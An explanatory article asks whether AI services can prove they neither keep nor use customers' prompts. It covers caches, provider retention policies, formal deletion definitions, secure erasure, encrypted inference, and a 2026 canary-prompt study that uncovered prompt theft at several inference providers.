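# Can AI systems be shown not to keep or use the information they process?

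## What does it mean to process information without keeping or using it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers called weights. The weights determine what the program computes after training. Most people use a model through a company that runs it on its own machines. Customers send the company text, called a prompt, and receive text back.

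Lawyers send contracts to AI services, doctors send patient notes and engineers send unreleased code. A service has to read a contract to summarize it, so the customer has to hand it over first and trust the service afterwards. Most customers want two assurances, that the service will not keep the document and that nobody will exploit its contents. Either can hold while the other fails. Whether anyone can check them depends on where a document goes once it arrives.

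### The path of a document

Suppose a lawyer pastes a merger agreement into an AI system and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an ID number. These tokens make up the model's context, the text available to it while it produces an answer. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Within moments, the machine overwrites most of the intermediate results, called activations, with new ones.

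Some of them have to last longer. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. In an operation called attention, the match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much the other token's value contributes to the result. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. The software saves the earlier keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

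The cache can take up tens of thousands of times as much memory as the text it is computed from. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as 2 × L × H × D × S × b, for a model with L layers, H key-value heads per layer (parallel copies of the attention operation) and keys and values of length D, reading S tokens at b bytes per number. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 such heads per layer and keys and values of length 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 320 KiB per token, so an agreement of 30,000 tokens would fill about 9 GiB. The cache is also a working copy of the agreement, because a model that has it in memory can go on quoting clauses without the original text.

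Most deployed AI systems do not update their weights during inference, the running of a trained model (S&P Global, 2026). *FlashAccel* (2026) describes all requests as sharing one set of weights, while each request has its own cache. The text in the prompt produces what many people take to be learning during use.

This gives the customer a decent argument. A model's answer depends on its weights, its context and some random numbers. If the merger agreement is in none of these when the next customer asks a question, it cannot affect the reply. If the operator has also erased the text and the cache, the service has done transient processing, which means it computed on an input and left only the permitted output. But the argument covers only the model, and the lawyer sent the agreement to a service, which includes more than the model.

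### Where traces remain

Even the cache tends to remain after the request is finished. Li and colleagues write that serving software once freed it when the answer was complete, but that chats and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) send the same opening text repeatedly, and a saved cache avoids processing that text twice. Serving engines therefore keep the cache, and *PrefillOnly* (2025) reports that existing ones do not free it immediately after a request. Clearing the graphics processor does not guarantee that the cache is gone, because some systems move it to ordinary memory and bring it back when they need it, as *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

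Other parts of the service record information for separate reasons. The table draws examples from OpenAI's unusually detailed public guide to what its interface for developers stores. The last four rows apply to language model services in general.

| Place | What stays there | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Keys and values computed from the prompt | Eviction; at OpenAI, 24 hours at most |
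| Stored conversations and files | The text itself | Deletion by the customer, or a fixed period such as 30 days |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, responses and the verdicts of automatic classifiers | 30 days at OpenAI, longer if law or safety requires |
| Safety-review copies | Flagged content, for staff to read | The provider's review and reporting rules |
| Tool containers | Files that the model's tools wrote while working | Expiry or deletion of the container |
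| Outside services | Whatever a connected tool sent them | Their own policies |
| Agent memory | Notes, summaries and search indexes | Deletion of each note and everything derived from it |
| Training sets | Copies, or examples made from them | Removal, which leaves already trained models unchanged |
| Later weights | Statistical traces, sometimes exact passages | No simple deletion |
| Outputs and their readers | Quotations, paraphrases, recollections | Nothing the provider controls |

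Information can move from one of these places to another. A log can become a training set, which can shape the next model's weights, and deleting the log after that doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Information is hardest to remove from people, because a reviewer who has read the purchase price in a flagged prompt can't be made to forget it.

Customers with sensitive work can apply to some providers for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after a request. OpenAI's version keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, but despite the name, features that ZDR doesn't cover may still store data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that even under ZDR, the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

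### Systems that change as people use them

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems by what carries information forward. A frozen system carries nothing from one query to the next. An in-context system accumulates text during a session and drops it at the end. A storage-based system writes to an external store and reads it back in later sessions. The assumption of unchanged weights can fail for a parameter-based system, which changes its own weights or structure after release. The paper describes memory features as already widely used and weight changes after release as a matter of research.

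*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers on updating weights during deployment, but some of these updates are rather harmless. In many of the designs, including the models that *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) examines, the main weights stay fixed and only a small set of "fast weights", specific to the text being processed, changes. Fast weights that vanish with the session raise only the same worry as a key-value cache. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for persistence, meaning whether the system writes what it met during one query back into a state that influences later behavior.

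Other designs do produce something that can be kept. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a document into an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, in a single pass. An operator who saved the adapter would keep information from the document in a form that searching for its text would not find. The paper also reports that, as of October 2026, most deployed systems still supply new information as text to a model whose weights stay fixed.

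The best-documented exceptions on the market come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor's Composer model learns from its users. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor has said that releasing a version of Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and gathering data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours.

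Composer's weights do not change while it answers a user. They change through ordinary training on a very short schedule, so the distinction offers little comfort to a customer worried about how their information might be used next week.

This kind of learning is still narrow. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observes that the online learners companies have shipped all learn one thing across a huge number of users. Tab, for example, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which edits people accept. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, found that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and the 2026 surveys suggest that this remains rare. In most current services, a document is therefore more likely to influence a later session through stored text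 than through changes to the model's weights. Stored text is also easier to undo, because an operator can delete a document from a store. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* compares removing a pattern from weights to brain surgery that nobody knows how to perform reliably.

### Two claims, two comparisons

Retention means that information from an input persists anywhere after the task it was supplied for. Use means that the information changes a later output, decision or model, whether or not a copy exists. Both are easier to define precisely by comparing this world with an imaginary one that is identical except that the lawyer never supplied the agreement.

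No retention then means that once the task is over, everything left in the service, and anywhere it sent data, is as it would have been in the other world. No use means that every later output, decision and model is as it would have been there. Both definitions exclude the summary the lawyer asked for. Because models generate text partly at random, two runs may differ by chance alone, so "as it would have been" refers to the probabilities of the possible results.

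A system can use a document without keeping it, because it can act on the document while it still has it. An insurer's software might read a doctor's letter to extract a policy number, raise the customer's premium because of a diagnosis in the same letter, and then delete every trace of the letter from the insurer's machines. A system can also keep a document without using it. If a provider writes the merger agreement to an encrypted backup that nobody ever opens, the agreement doesn't change any output, decision or model. But the provider has still kept it, and there is a risk that someone will steal the backup or a court will order its disclosure.

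OpenAI's Private Safety Processing falls between these cases. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how it looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's related requests. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. If this works as described, OpenAI keeps no text it can read. But it still uses the text, in a deliberately narrow way, because the signal depends on what customers wrote and exists so that OpenAI can respond to it.

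Computer security has a name for the strictest form of the no-use claim. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982 for machines that handle secret and public data together. A machine has the property if changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an observer without clearance can see. Two one-line programs show the difference:

    A:  output = 2 × public
    B:  output = 2 × public + (secret mod 2)

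Suppose the public number is 5. Program A outputs 10 whatever the secret is. Program B outputs 10 if the secret is even and 11 if it is odd. Program B stores nothing, but anyone who knows the public number can tell from its output whether the secret is even or odd.

What counts as interference also depends on what the observer can measure. Suppose a service shares one key-value cache among its customers. A stranger whose prompt begins with exactly the same text as the lawyer's may get an answer sooner, because the machine skips work it has already done. The answer's text is the same in both worlds, but a stranger who times the response can tell them apart.

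Noninterference is also a property of pairs of runs, which makes it awkward to audit. A complete record of one run can show that a machine wrote a copy to disk, but usually not whether a different secret would have changed the output. To find that out, an auditor has to run the machine again with the secret changed, or reason about all possible runs together.

### Promises, tests and proofs

Customers today mostly rely on companies' promises about how their data will be handled. For example, OpenAI states that since March 1, 2023 it has not trained its models on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in. Such a promise has some value, particularly in a contract, because a customer who discovers a breach can sue. But customers can't tell from using the service whether the company is keeping its promise.

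A test is better evidence, provided it could have failed. For example, the lawyer can plant a canary by adding a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits to the agreement and nowhere else, then look for it later. The chance of guessing such a code is about one in 3 × 10³⁸, so if the service prints it for a stranger a month later, somebody retained it. Asking a chatbot whether it has kept a document is not such a test, because the model ordinarily has no access to the provider's logs and its reply does not depend on what they contain.

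Failing to draw out the code is much weaker evidence. If each question has a probability p of drawing it out, then n questions in a row will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a thousand failures, p could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. More questions lower that figure but never bring it to zero. The calculation also covers only the kind of questions the tester asked. A backup tape containing the agreement would pass every such test because it can't answer questions. Tests can miss influence in the same way. With the secrets 4 and 8, program B gives 10 both times, just as program A does.

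Ruling out every case at once requires a proof, or something close to one, and every proof depends on assumptions. For program A, the proof is simple because the secret does not appear in the formula, but it still assumes that the machine runs only that formula. Attestation addresses this assumption with a hardware-signed statement of which code is running inside a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes such an environment as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. The customer still has to trust the chip and its maker, and someone has to have checked that the attested code does not keep the information.

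There is no such glance when a language model has the agreement in its context. Through attention, every earlier token can influence every later one, so the secret is an input to the calculation of the next word from the start.

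## Can anyone prove that no copy was kept?

If the lawyer asks the service to delete the merger agreement and prove that it has done so, the service can send a log, a signed certificate or an answer to any question the lawyer asks. None of this proves the deletion, because a service with a hidden copy could send the same things.

Suppose an honest server deletes the file and then answers every challenge by running some program on the data it has left. A dishonest server can copy the file to a disk it never mentions, then do the same. The lawyer receives the same messages from both, so analyzing the messages can't tell the servers apart. This argument assumes that the server has somewhere to put a copy and that copying leaves the original unchanged. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, accept that proving deletion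 is impossible in general, since a malicious company can always make secret copies, but they allow for exceptions when the company has limited storage or the data is quantum.

### What an honest service would have to do

Garg and colleagues set the dishonest server aside and take up an easier problem. How can a service that really wants to forget someone's data tell whether it has succeeded? Their definition, deletion compliance, starts from the same two worlds as "no retention": a real one, in which a person sends data to a company and later asks for its deletion, and an ideal one, in which that person stays silent. The company complies if its memory and everything outsiders have seen, taken together, have almost the same probability distribution in both worlds. "Almost" means that for any yes-or-no test D of that evidence,

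    | Pr[D = yes, real world] − Pr[D = yes, ideal world] | ≤ ε

where ε is a number that the designers can make vanishingly small by raising a security setting.

Erasing the file is often not enough. If a server stores its customers' files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can show that the file existed and how long it was. Garg and colleagues suggest history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory depends only on their current contents, not on earlier additions or deletions. The condition on outsiders is harder to meet, because if the company ever showed the data to anyone else, the outsiders' records differ between the two worlds, and erasing the data afterwards can't fix that.

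This rules out a public bulletin board, where people post things so that others will read them. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) objects that the definition confuses deletion with privacy. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining deletion as control instead. Under this definition, a service may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the service's memory must be explainable without her, taking everyone else's actions as given.

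The test records every message that other people sent to the service, then replays those messages to a fresh copy with Alice absent. The replay may use different random choices from the original run, provided they look like ordinary ones. It must end with exactly the same memory as the original run, except with some small probability δ. If Bob copied Alice's post onto the board under his own name, his copy may stay, because his message is part of the replay.

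Deletion as control suits a social network better than a law firm. If the service showed the merger agreement to a rival bidder on Monday and the lawyer asked for deletion on Tuesday, the service could still satisfy the definition. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a company trains a model with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can alter the result, and then deletes the dataset, it can ignore later deletion requests, leave the model unchanged, and still satisfy the definition. This is defensible because training would have been about as likely to produce the same model without that person's data.

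Both definitions take effect only when someone asks for deletion, but the data may be stolen or subpoenaed before then. *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) introduced pan-privacy for programs that read a stream of items and can discard each one immediately. The definition compares two streams that are identical except for everything one person contributed. An intruder inspects the program's memory once, without warning, and also reads its outputs. Any finding must be at most e^ε times as likely with one stream as with the other, where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the guarantee.

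A program can count people without recording who they are. If a website wants to know what fraction of the people on a list have visited it, it can keep one bit for each person and set every bit at the start by tossing a fair coin. Whenever someone visits, the site redraws that person's bit, this time with a 0.625 probability of getting a 1. Further visits only repeat the draw, so the bit doesn't show how often anyone came. If 40 percent of the people visited, about 55 percent of the bits will be 1, and the site can work back from 55 to 40. But if an intruder thought there was a 50 percent chance that a particular person had visited, finding a 1 for that person should raise the estimate to only about 56 percent.

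Such programs would be much easier to design if they could keep an encryption key in a secret place. Dwork and colleagues don't rely on one, because whatever can force a company to hand over data can also force it to hand over a key. They also prove that no program with finite memory can do this counting task and stay private through two unannounced intrusions. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) extends the idea to intruders on a user's device, such as the next person to use a library computer.

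Pan-privacy gives the lawyer little protection. It assumes that reading an item, computing on it and updating the memory happen in a single step that an intruder cannot see inside. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but with a language model the step would have to cover the whole session, because the agreement stays in the context and the cache throughout. The method also works by hiding one person's data among many people's, so it cannot hide an agreement that is summarized on its own.

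A more basic difficulty is that these definitions all describe programs, and a service could publish a program that satisfies them all while running a different one. The lawyer still needs evidence of what the service's machine is actually running.

### Leaving no room for a copy

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to check that cheap wireless sensors, which might be carrying malicious software, have erased their memory. Suppose a device has exactly 16 GB of writable memory. A verifier sends it 16 GB of fresh random data and then asks for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can return it only by storing every bit, which leaves no space for whatever was there before.

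The proof relies on counting. If a device with n bits of memory secretly keeps b bits of its old contents, the remaining n − b bits can take only 2^(n−b) different values. The verifier chose among 2^n possible strings, so the device can return the right one with probability at most 2^(−b). If it keeps 100 bits, about a dozen characters, its chance is less than one in 10³⁰. This limit holds however much computing power the device has.

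Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short checksum instead. An ordinary checksum wouldn't work, because the device could compute it as the data streamed past and store none of it. Their version needs a key, which is the last part of the random data, so the device can't begin until everything else has arrived. Sending the data to a sensor with 644 KB of memory took about 59 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, sending 16 GB would take about 13 seconds.

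They also consider checking only a sample of 512 of the 5,120 memory blocks. This almost always catches a device that has held back 51 blocks, but it catches a device that has held back one block only about one time in ten, and a single block is 128 bytes, which is enough to store a purchase price.

The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device communicates with nobody else during the test. A server in a data centre can send the agreement to a machine in the next rack beforehand, pass the test and fetch the agreement back afterwards. Or it can keep the agreement and store the verifier's random data on the other machine. To prevent this, the verifier would have to simultaneously fill every disk, memory chip and backup tape the operator can use, and the operator can always rent more storage.

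Newer protocols remove part of the problem by timing the device's replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a fast enough reply leaves no time to consult a distant helper. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) uses this limit to drop the assumption that the device is cut off from everyone else. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory. In their example of a device with 8 KB of memory, 71 timed exchanges let the verifier conclude that 90 percent of the memory is erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. But timing only prevents outside help during the test, and cannot rule out a copy sent elsewhere beforehand.

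### Data that nobody can copy

Unlike ordinary bits, an arbitrary quantum state cannot be copied under the laws of physics. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to build a scheme in which someone holding an encrypted file can prove to its owner that they have given up any chance of reading it.

Alice writes random bits into qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, using one of two settings chosen at random for each. Measuring a qubit with the setting she used returns her bit, while measuring it with the other setting gives a random result and destroys the bit. The bits written with one setting mask the message, and the rest serve as checks. Bob doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, he measures every qubit with the setting used for the check bits and sends Alice the results. If they match her record of the check bits, she knows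 that he has destroyed the mask.

A cheating Bob could measure everything with the mask setting to read the file once he gets the key. He would then have to guess the check bits, and would get 100 of them right with probability 2^(−100). The full scheme also includes error correction for noisy equipment, and a scrambling step so that Bob can learn nothing about the message from a few leftover bits.

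All this works only if Bob doesn't have the key until he has sent his certificate. If he had it earlier, he could decrypt the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid certificate. A storage company could therefore prove that it can no longer read the lawyer's agreement, but an AI service that summarizes the agreement in the ordinary way has to read it first, and no later measurement can certify that the service kept no copy.

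Alice and Bob only have to prepare and measure single qubits, but the qubits have to travel over a quantum channel, and the storage company has to keep them undisturbed for as long as it holds the file. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) gives a version in which only the recipient needs quantum hardware and all communication is over ordinary channels. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) combines certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The server would need a quantum computer to work on a file encrypted with both.

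### Computing without seeing the document

Homomorphic encryption on its own runs on ordinary computers. The customer's computer encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server can still copy the data, but the copies are useless to anyone without the key. Given encryptions of 3 and 4, the server can compute an encryption of their product, 12, without learning any of the three numbers. It can chain such steps to run a whole model and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt.

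Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, which suits this method. Designers have to replace everything else, such as the exponentials in attention, with polynomials that approximate it closely enough. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further computation. When that capacity runs out, the server has to restore it through bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation.

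Secure multiparty computation instead splits the document among several servers. To share the number 7 between two servers, the customer picks a random number r, sends r to one server and sends 7 − r to the other, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Each server sees only a random number. The servers can add shared numbers separately, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model multiplies constantly. *FuseFSS* (2026), a recent two-server system, must also generate key material for each run, and its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

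The copying obstacle applies to the shares too, because neither server can prove that it has deleted its own. Anyone who later combines the two shares can reconstruct the document. The shares must therefore stay separate for as long as the contents matter, which for a trade secret could be decades.

Both methods are still very slow. The table gives results for homomorphic encryption from four 2026 papers: *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues), *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues), a paper by Fan, Chen and colleagues on their system, Themis, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. The A100 and H100 are data-centre graphics processors.

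| Source | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 8 billion weights | Write one token | One A100 | 1.61 minutes |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
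| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | Write one token, including the choice of token | GPU server | 544 seconds |

*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists two multiparty computation systems from 2023 that run a model with 7 billion weights. PUMA takes 200 seconds per token and BumbleBee takes 832. The paper reports 1.61 seconds per token for its own homomorphic method, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because it is an average over 1,000 tokens, for models that a developer has adapted with small add-on weights.

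At 1.61 minutes per token, a 300-token summary would take about eight hours. Without encryption, an A100 serving one customer with Llama-3-8B needs at least roughly 8 milliseconds per token, the time it takes to read all the model's weights. Encryption therefore makes generating text roughly ten thousand times slower. It also takes more memory. In Yu and colleagues' system, the encrypted key-value cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB, more than a hundred times its normal size. The prompts in these tests are also very short, and the merger agreement is more than 200 times as long as a 128-token prompt.

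GPT-2 is slow for its size partly because the server also chooses each token under encryption, which lets the customer stay offline until the whole answer is ready. For Llama-3-8B, the same paper projects about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token, even with an encrypted cache and a context of only 32 tokens.

Processing times are falling quickly, though. On the same H100, Fan and colleagues took 1,651.9 seconds to read their prompt with THOR, a design from 2025, and 366.4 seconds with their own design. Two months later, You and colleagues reported 94.5 seconds. Accuracy seems to be a smaller problem than speed. Yu and colleagues found that their approximations left Llama-3-8B's score for predicting text unchanged to two decimal places.

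With encrypted inference, the server can still keep the encrypted prompt forever, and anyone who obtains the key or breaks the encryption can read it. Fan and colleagues treat the prompt's length and the running time as public, and they assume that the server runs the computation it promised. But the customer doesn't have to trust the operator's claims about what it stores, because the customer's own software encrypts the text before sending it. Running the model on plain text inside a trusted execution environment takes much less computation, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

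## What do AI providers keep, and what have tests of their promises found?

Encrypted inference is too slow for everyday work, so a lawyer who wants a merger agreement summarized today will probably send it as readable text and rely on the provider's retention policy. Which policy applies can depend on how the lawyer gets access to the model, since the same model may be available through a free chat account, a business subscription, a developer interface and several cloud companies. The newsletter meshintelligence compared six providers in *Who Reads Your Prompts* and found that their commitments differ greatly. The terms for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, depend on which account the customer logs in with.

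### What the policies allow

Axoflow, which sells software for handling security data, says that the major providers' business contracts all rule out training on customers' data, and that the risk of training is in free and consumer accounts. Whether providers store the data is a separate question. The table lists the providers' rules for consumer chats in late 2025.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Exceptions |
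|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if law or security requires |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules, and seven for the classifiers' scores |
| Gemini app (Google) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them |

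Developers had separate terms. Google, for example, kept prompts sent through its Gemini developer interface for 55 days to monitor abuse, while OpenAI kept developers' prompts for 30 days. The exceptions make all these periods hard to rely on, because users usually can't tell whether a classifier has flagged a chat. Someone who deleted a Claude conversation might not know whether it would be gone in a month or in two years.

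Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the ordinary log that a provider would search for signs of misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. A firm whose own rules required ZDR then had to change those rules or go without the model. In September, Anthropic softened the requirement by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which such firms would keep the records on their own servers or with particular cloud companies. It planned to start the program that autumn, and until then it let eligible enterprise customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention at Anthropic. At about the same time, OpenAI promised that approved business customers could use its most capable models with ZDR.

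Under Anthropic's program, the conversations still exist after the task ends, so this is not strictly zero retention, but the customer holds them instead of Anthropic. Someone who broke into Anthropic's log store would not find the merger agreement there, and a law firm already has its own copy to protect.

### Courts, contractors and trackers

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data it intended to delete. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might be evidence. The order applied to free and paid consumer accounts and to ordinary use of the developer interface, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version, or customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

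Someone who deleted a chat on June 1 that year would normally have expected OpenAI to erase it by about July 1. Instead, OpenAI had to keep it, and the user, who was not a party to the case, had no say. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but the company kept some of what it had already preserved. Under a separate order, which a district judge upheld in January 2026, it had to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

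The episode is the best argument for zero data retention (ZDR), since a provider can't be forced to hand over logs it never wrote. Axoflow describes 30-day deletion as a default that litigation can override, and says storing nothing is the only reliable way to keep data out of a discovery order.

People and outside software can also retain information after the provider's deletion date. In September 2026 it emerged that contractors had read ChatGPT conversations. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, found that data from AI chats was reaching trackers, which are code that other companies supply to websites to follow their visitors. A tracker can send information straight from the user's browser to the company that owns it. If the AI provider then deletes its own copy on schedule, the tracker company's copy is unaffected.

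Many AI products also rely on companies their users have never heard of. In November 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, had disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data, including some users' conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking program.

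### Two million planted secrets

A customer can't inspect all these companies, but can send them fake secrets and wait to see whether anyone uses one. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), by HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, describes a large test of this kind. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each prompt containing its own fake secrets.

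The canaries included web links, hostnames, passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys opened empty accounts in which Amazon recorded every action. Dragos put each secret in one prompt and nowhere else, so any attempt to use it meant that a person or a program had read that prompt. Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

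Such a test reaches places that questions to a model cannot, because anyone who finds a working key in a log may try it.

Dragos also mapped the routes its prompts took. Many customers use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests through one interface and passes them to a pool of companies that run the models. Dragos included a link to an image on its own server, and each machine that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger error messages. Each gateway wraps the error message it receives from the machine behind it, so the layers show the chain. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. Everyone along such a route can read the full prompt and response.

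Attackers had been stealing data from three companies that host models, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. The largest theft was from a provider to which Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request sent in those periods.

The thieves gave themselves away by using the keys so heavily. In some cases they tried the keys within hours, then listed stored files, searched for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep their access. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total. One attacker had apparently broken into two of the providers, since secrets sent to both turned up together on one rented server. The compromised machines were also processing real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those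 too.

In the October theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies adds that a retention setting could not have protected those requests if the provider applied it only after that point. This is an interpretation of the pattern, and nobody has published a confirmed cause.

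In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The thefts don't show that the providers broke their promise, because an intruder could copy each prompt as it arrived even if the provider erased it right after answering. But ZDR covers only what the provider stores, and the lawyer probably wanted to know whether anyone would end up with the agreement.

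Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI services collected prompts without breaking into anything. They offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. The person also tried several of the AWS keys found in prompts. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a gateway that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling its customers. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped.

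### The links that somebody opened

A Chinese AI company opened the secret links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. It opened the links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". It also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to American companies hosting the same models, so information was reaching it from those companies too. Moore's post did not name the Chinese company, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax.

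According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It acknowledged that OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no sign that prompts or responses reached outsiders in the requests it checked. It has since deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

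An automatic scanner may plausibly explain many of the visits. Opening a link is weaker evidence of misuse than trying a stolen key, because ordinary security software opens links to check whether they are dangerous. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports on an email in which OpenRouter told users that test links sent to MiniMax models had been opened 40 to 130 hours later. Even if a scanner opened the links, something from those prompts must have been stored for days.

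One link lasted much longer. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it, someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a security log containing the complete link would also explain the post. The episode is strong evidence that the link was kept and that people could access it, but it doesn't show whether the text around the link was kept too.

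The problem extends beyond one company or country. A large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos included it in a single request to the provider's search service. There is good reason for a search service to open links while answering a request, but not to keep a private link for two months afterward.

### How the companies responded

On November 22, three days after Moore's post, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. The 125 endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged and to others OpenRouter included as a precaution, so the number doesn't measure how many providers had broken a promise. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own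 systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected.

It is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, checking whether providers forward requests to others, and asking for assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. This improves on accepting a provider's word. Until then, some endpoints had kept the ZDR label while their operators were not following their own policies.

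As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, based on a social media post. Dragos has not named the three breached companies either, and they may not be the three that OpenRouter removed.

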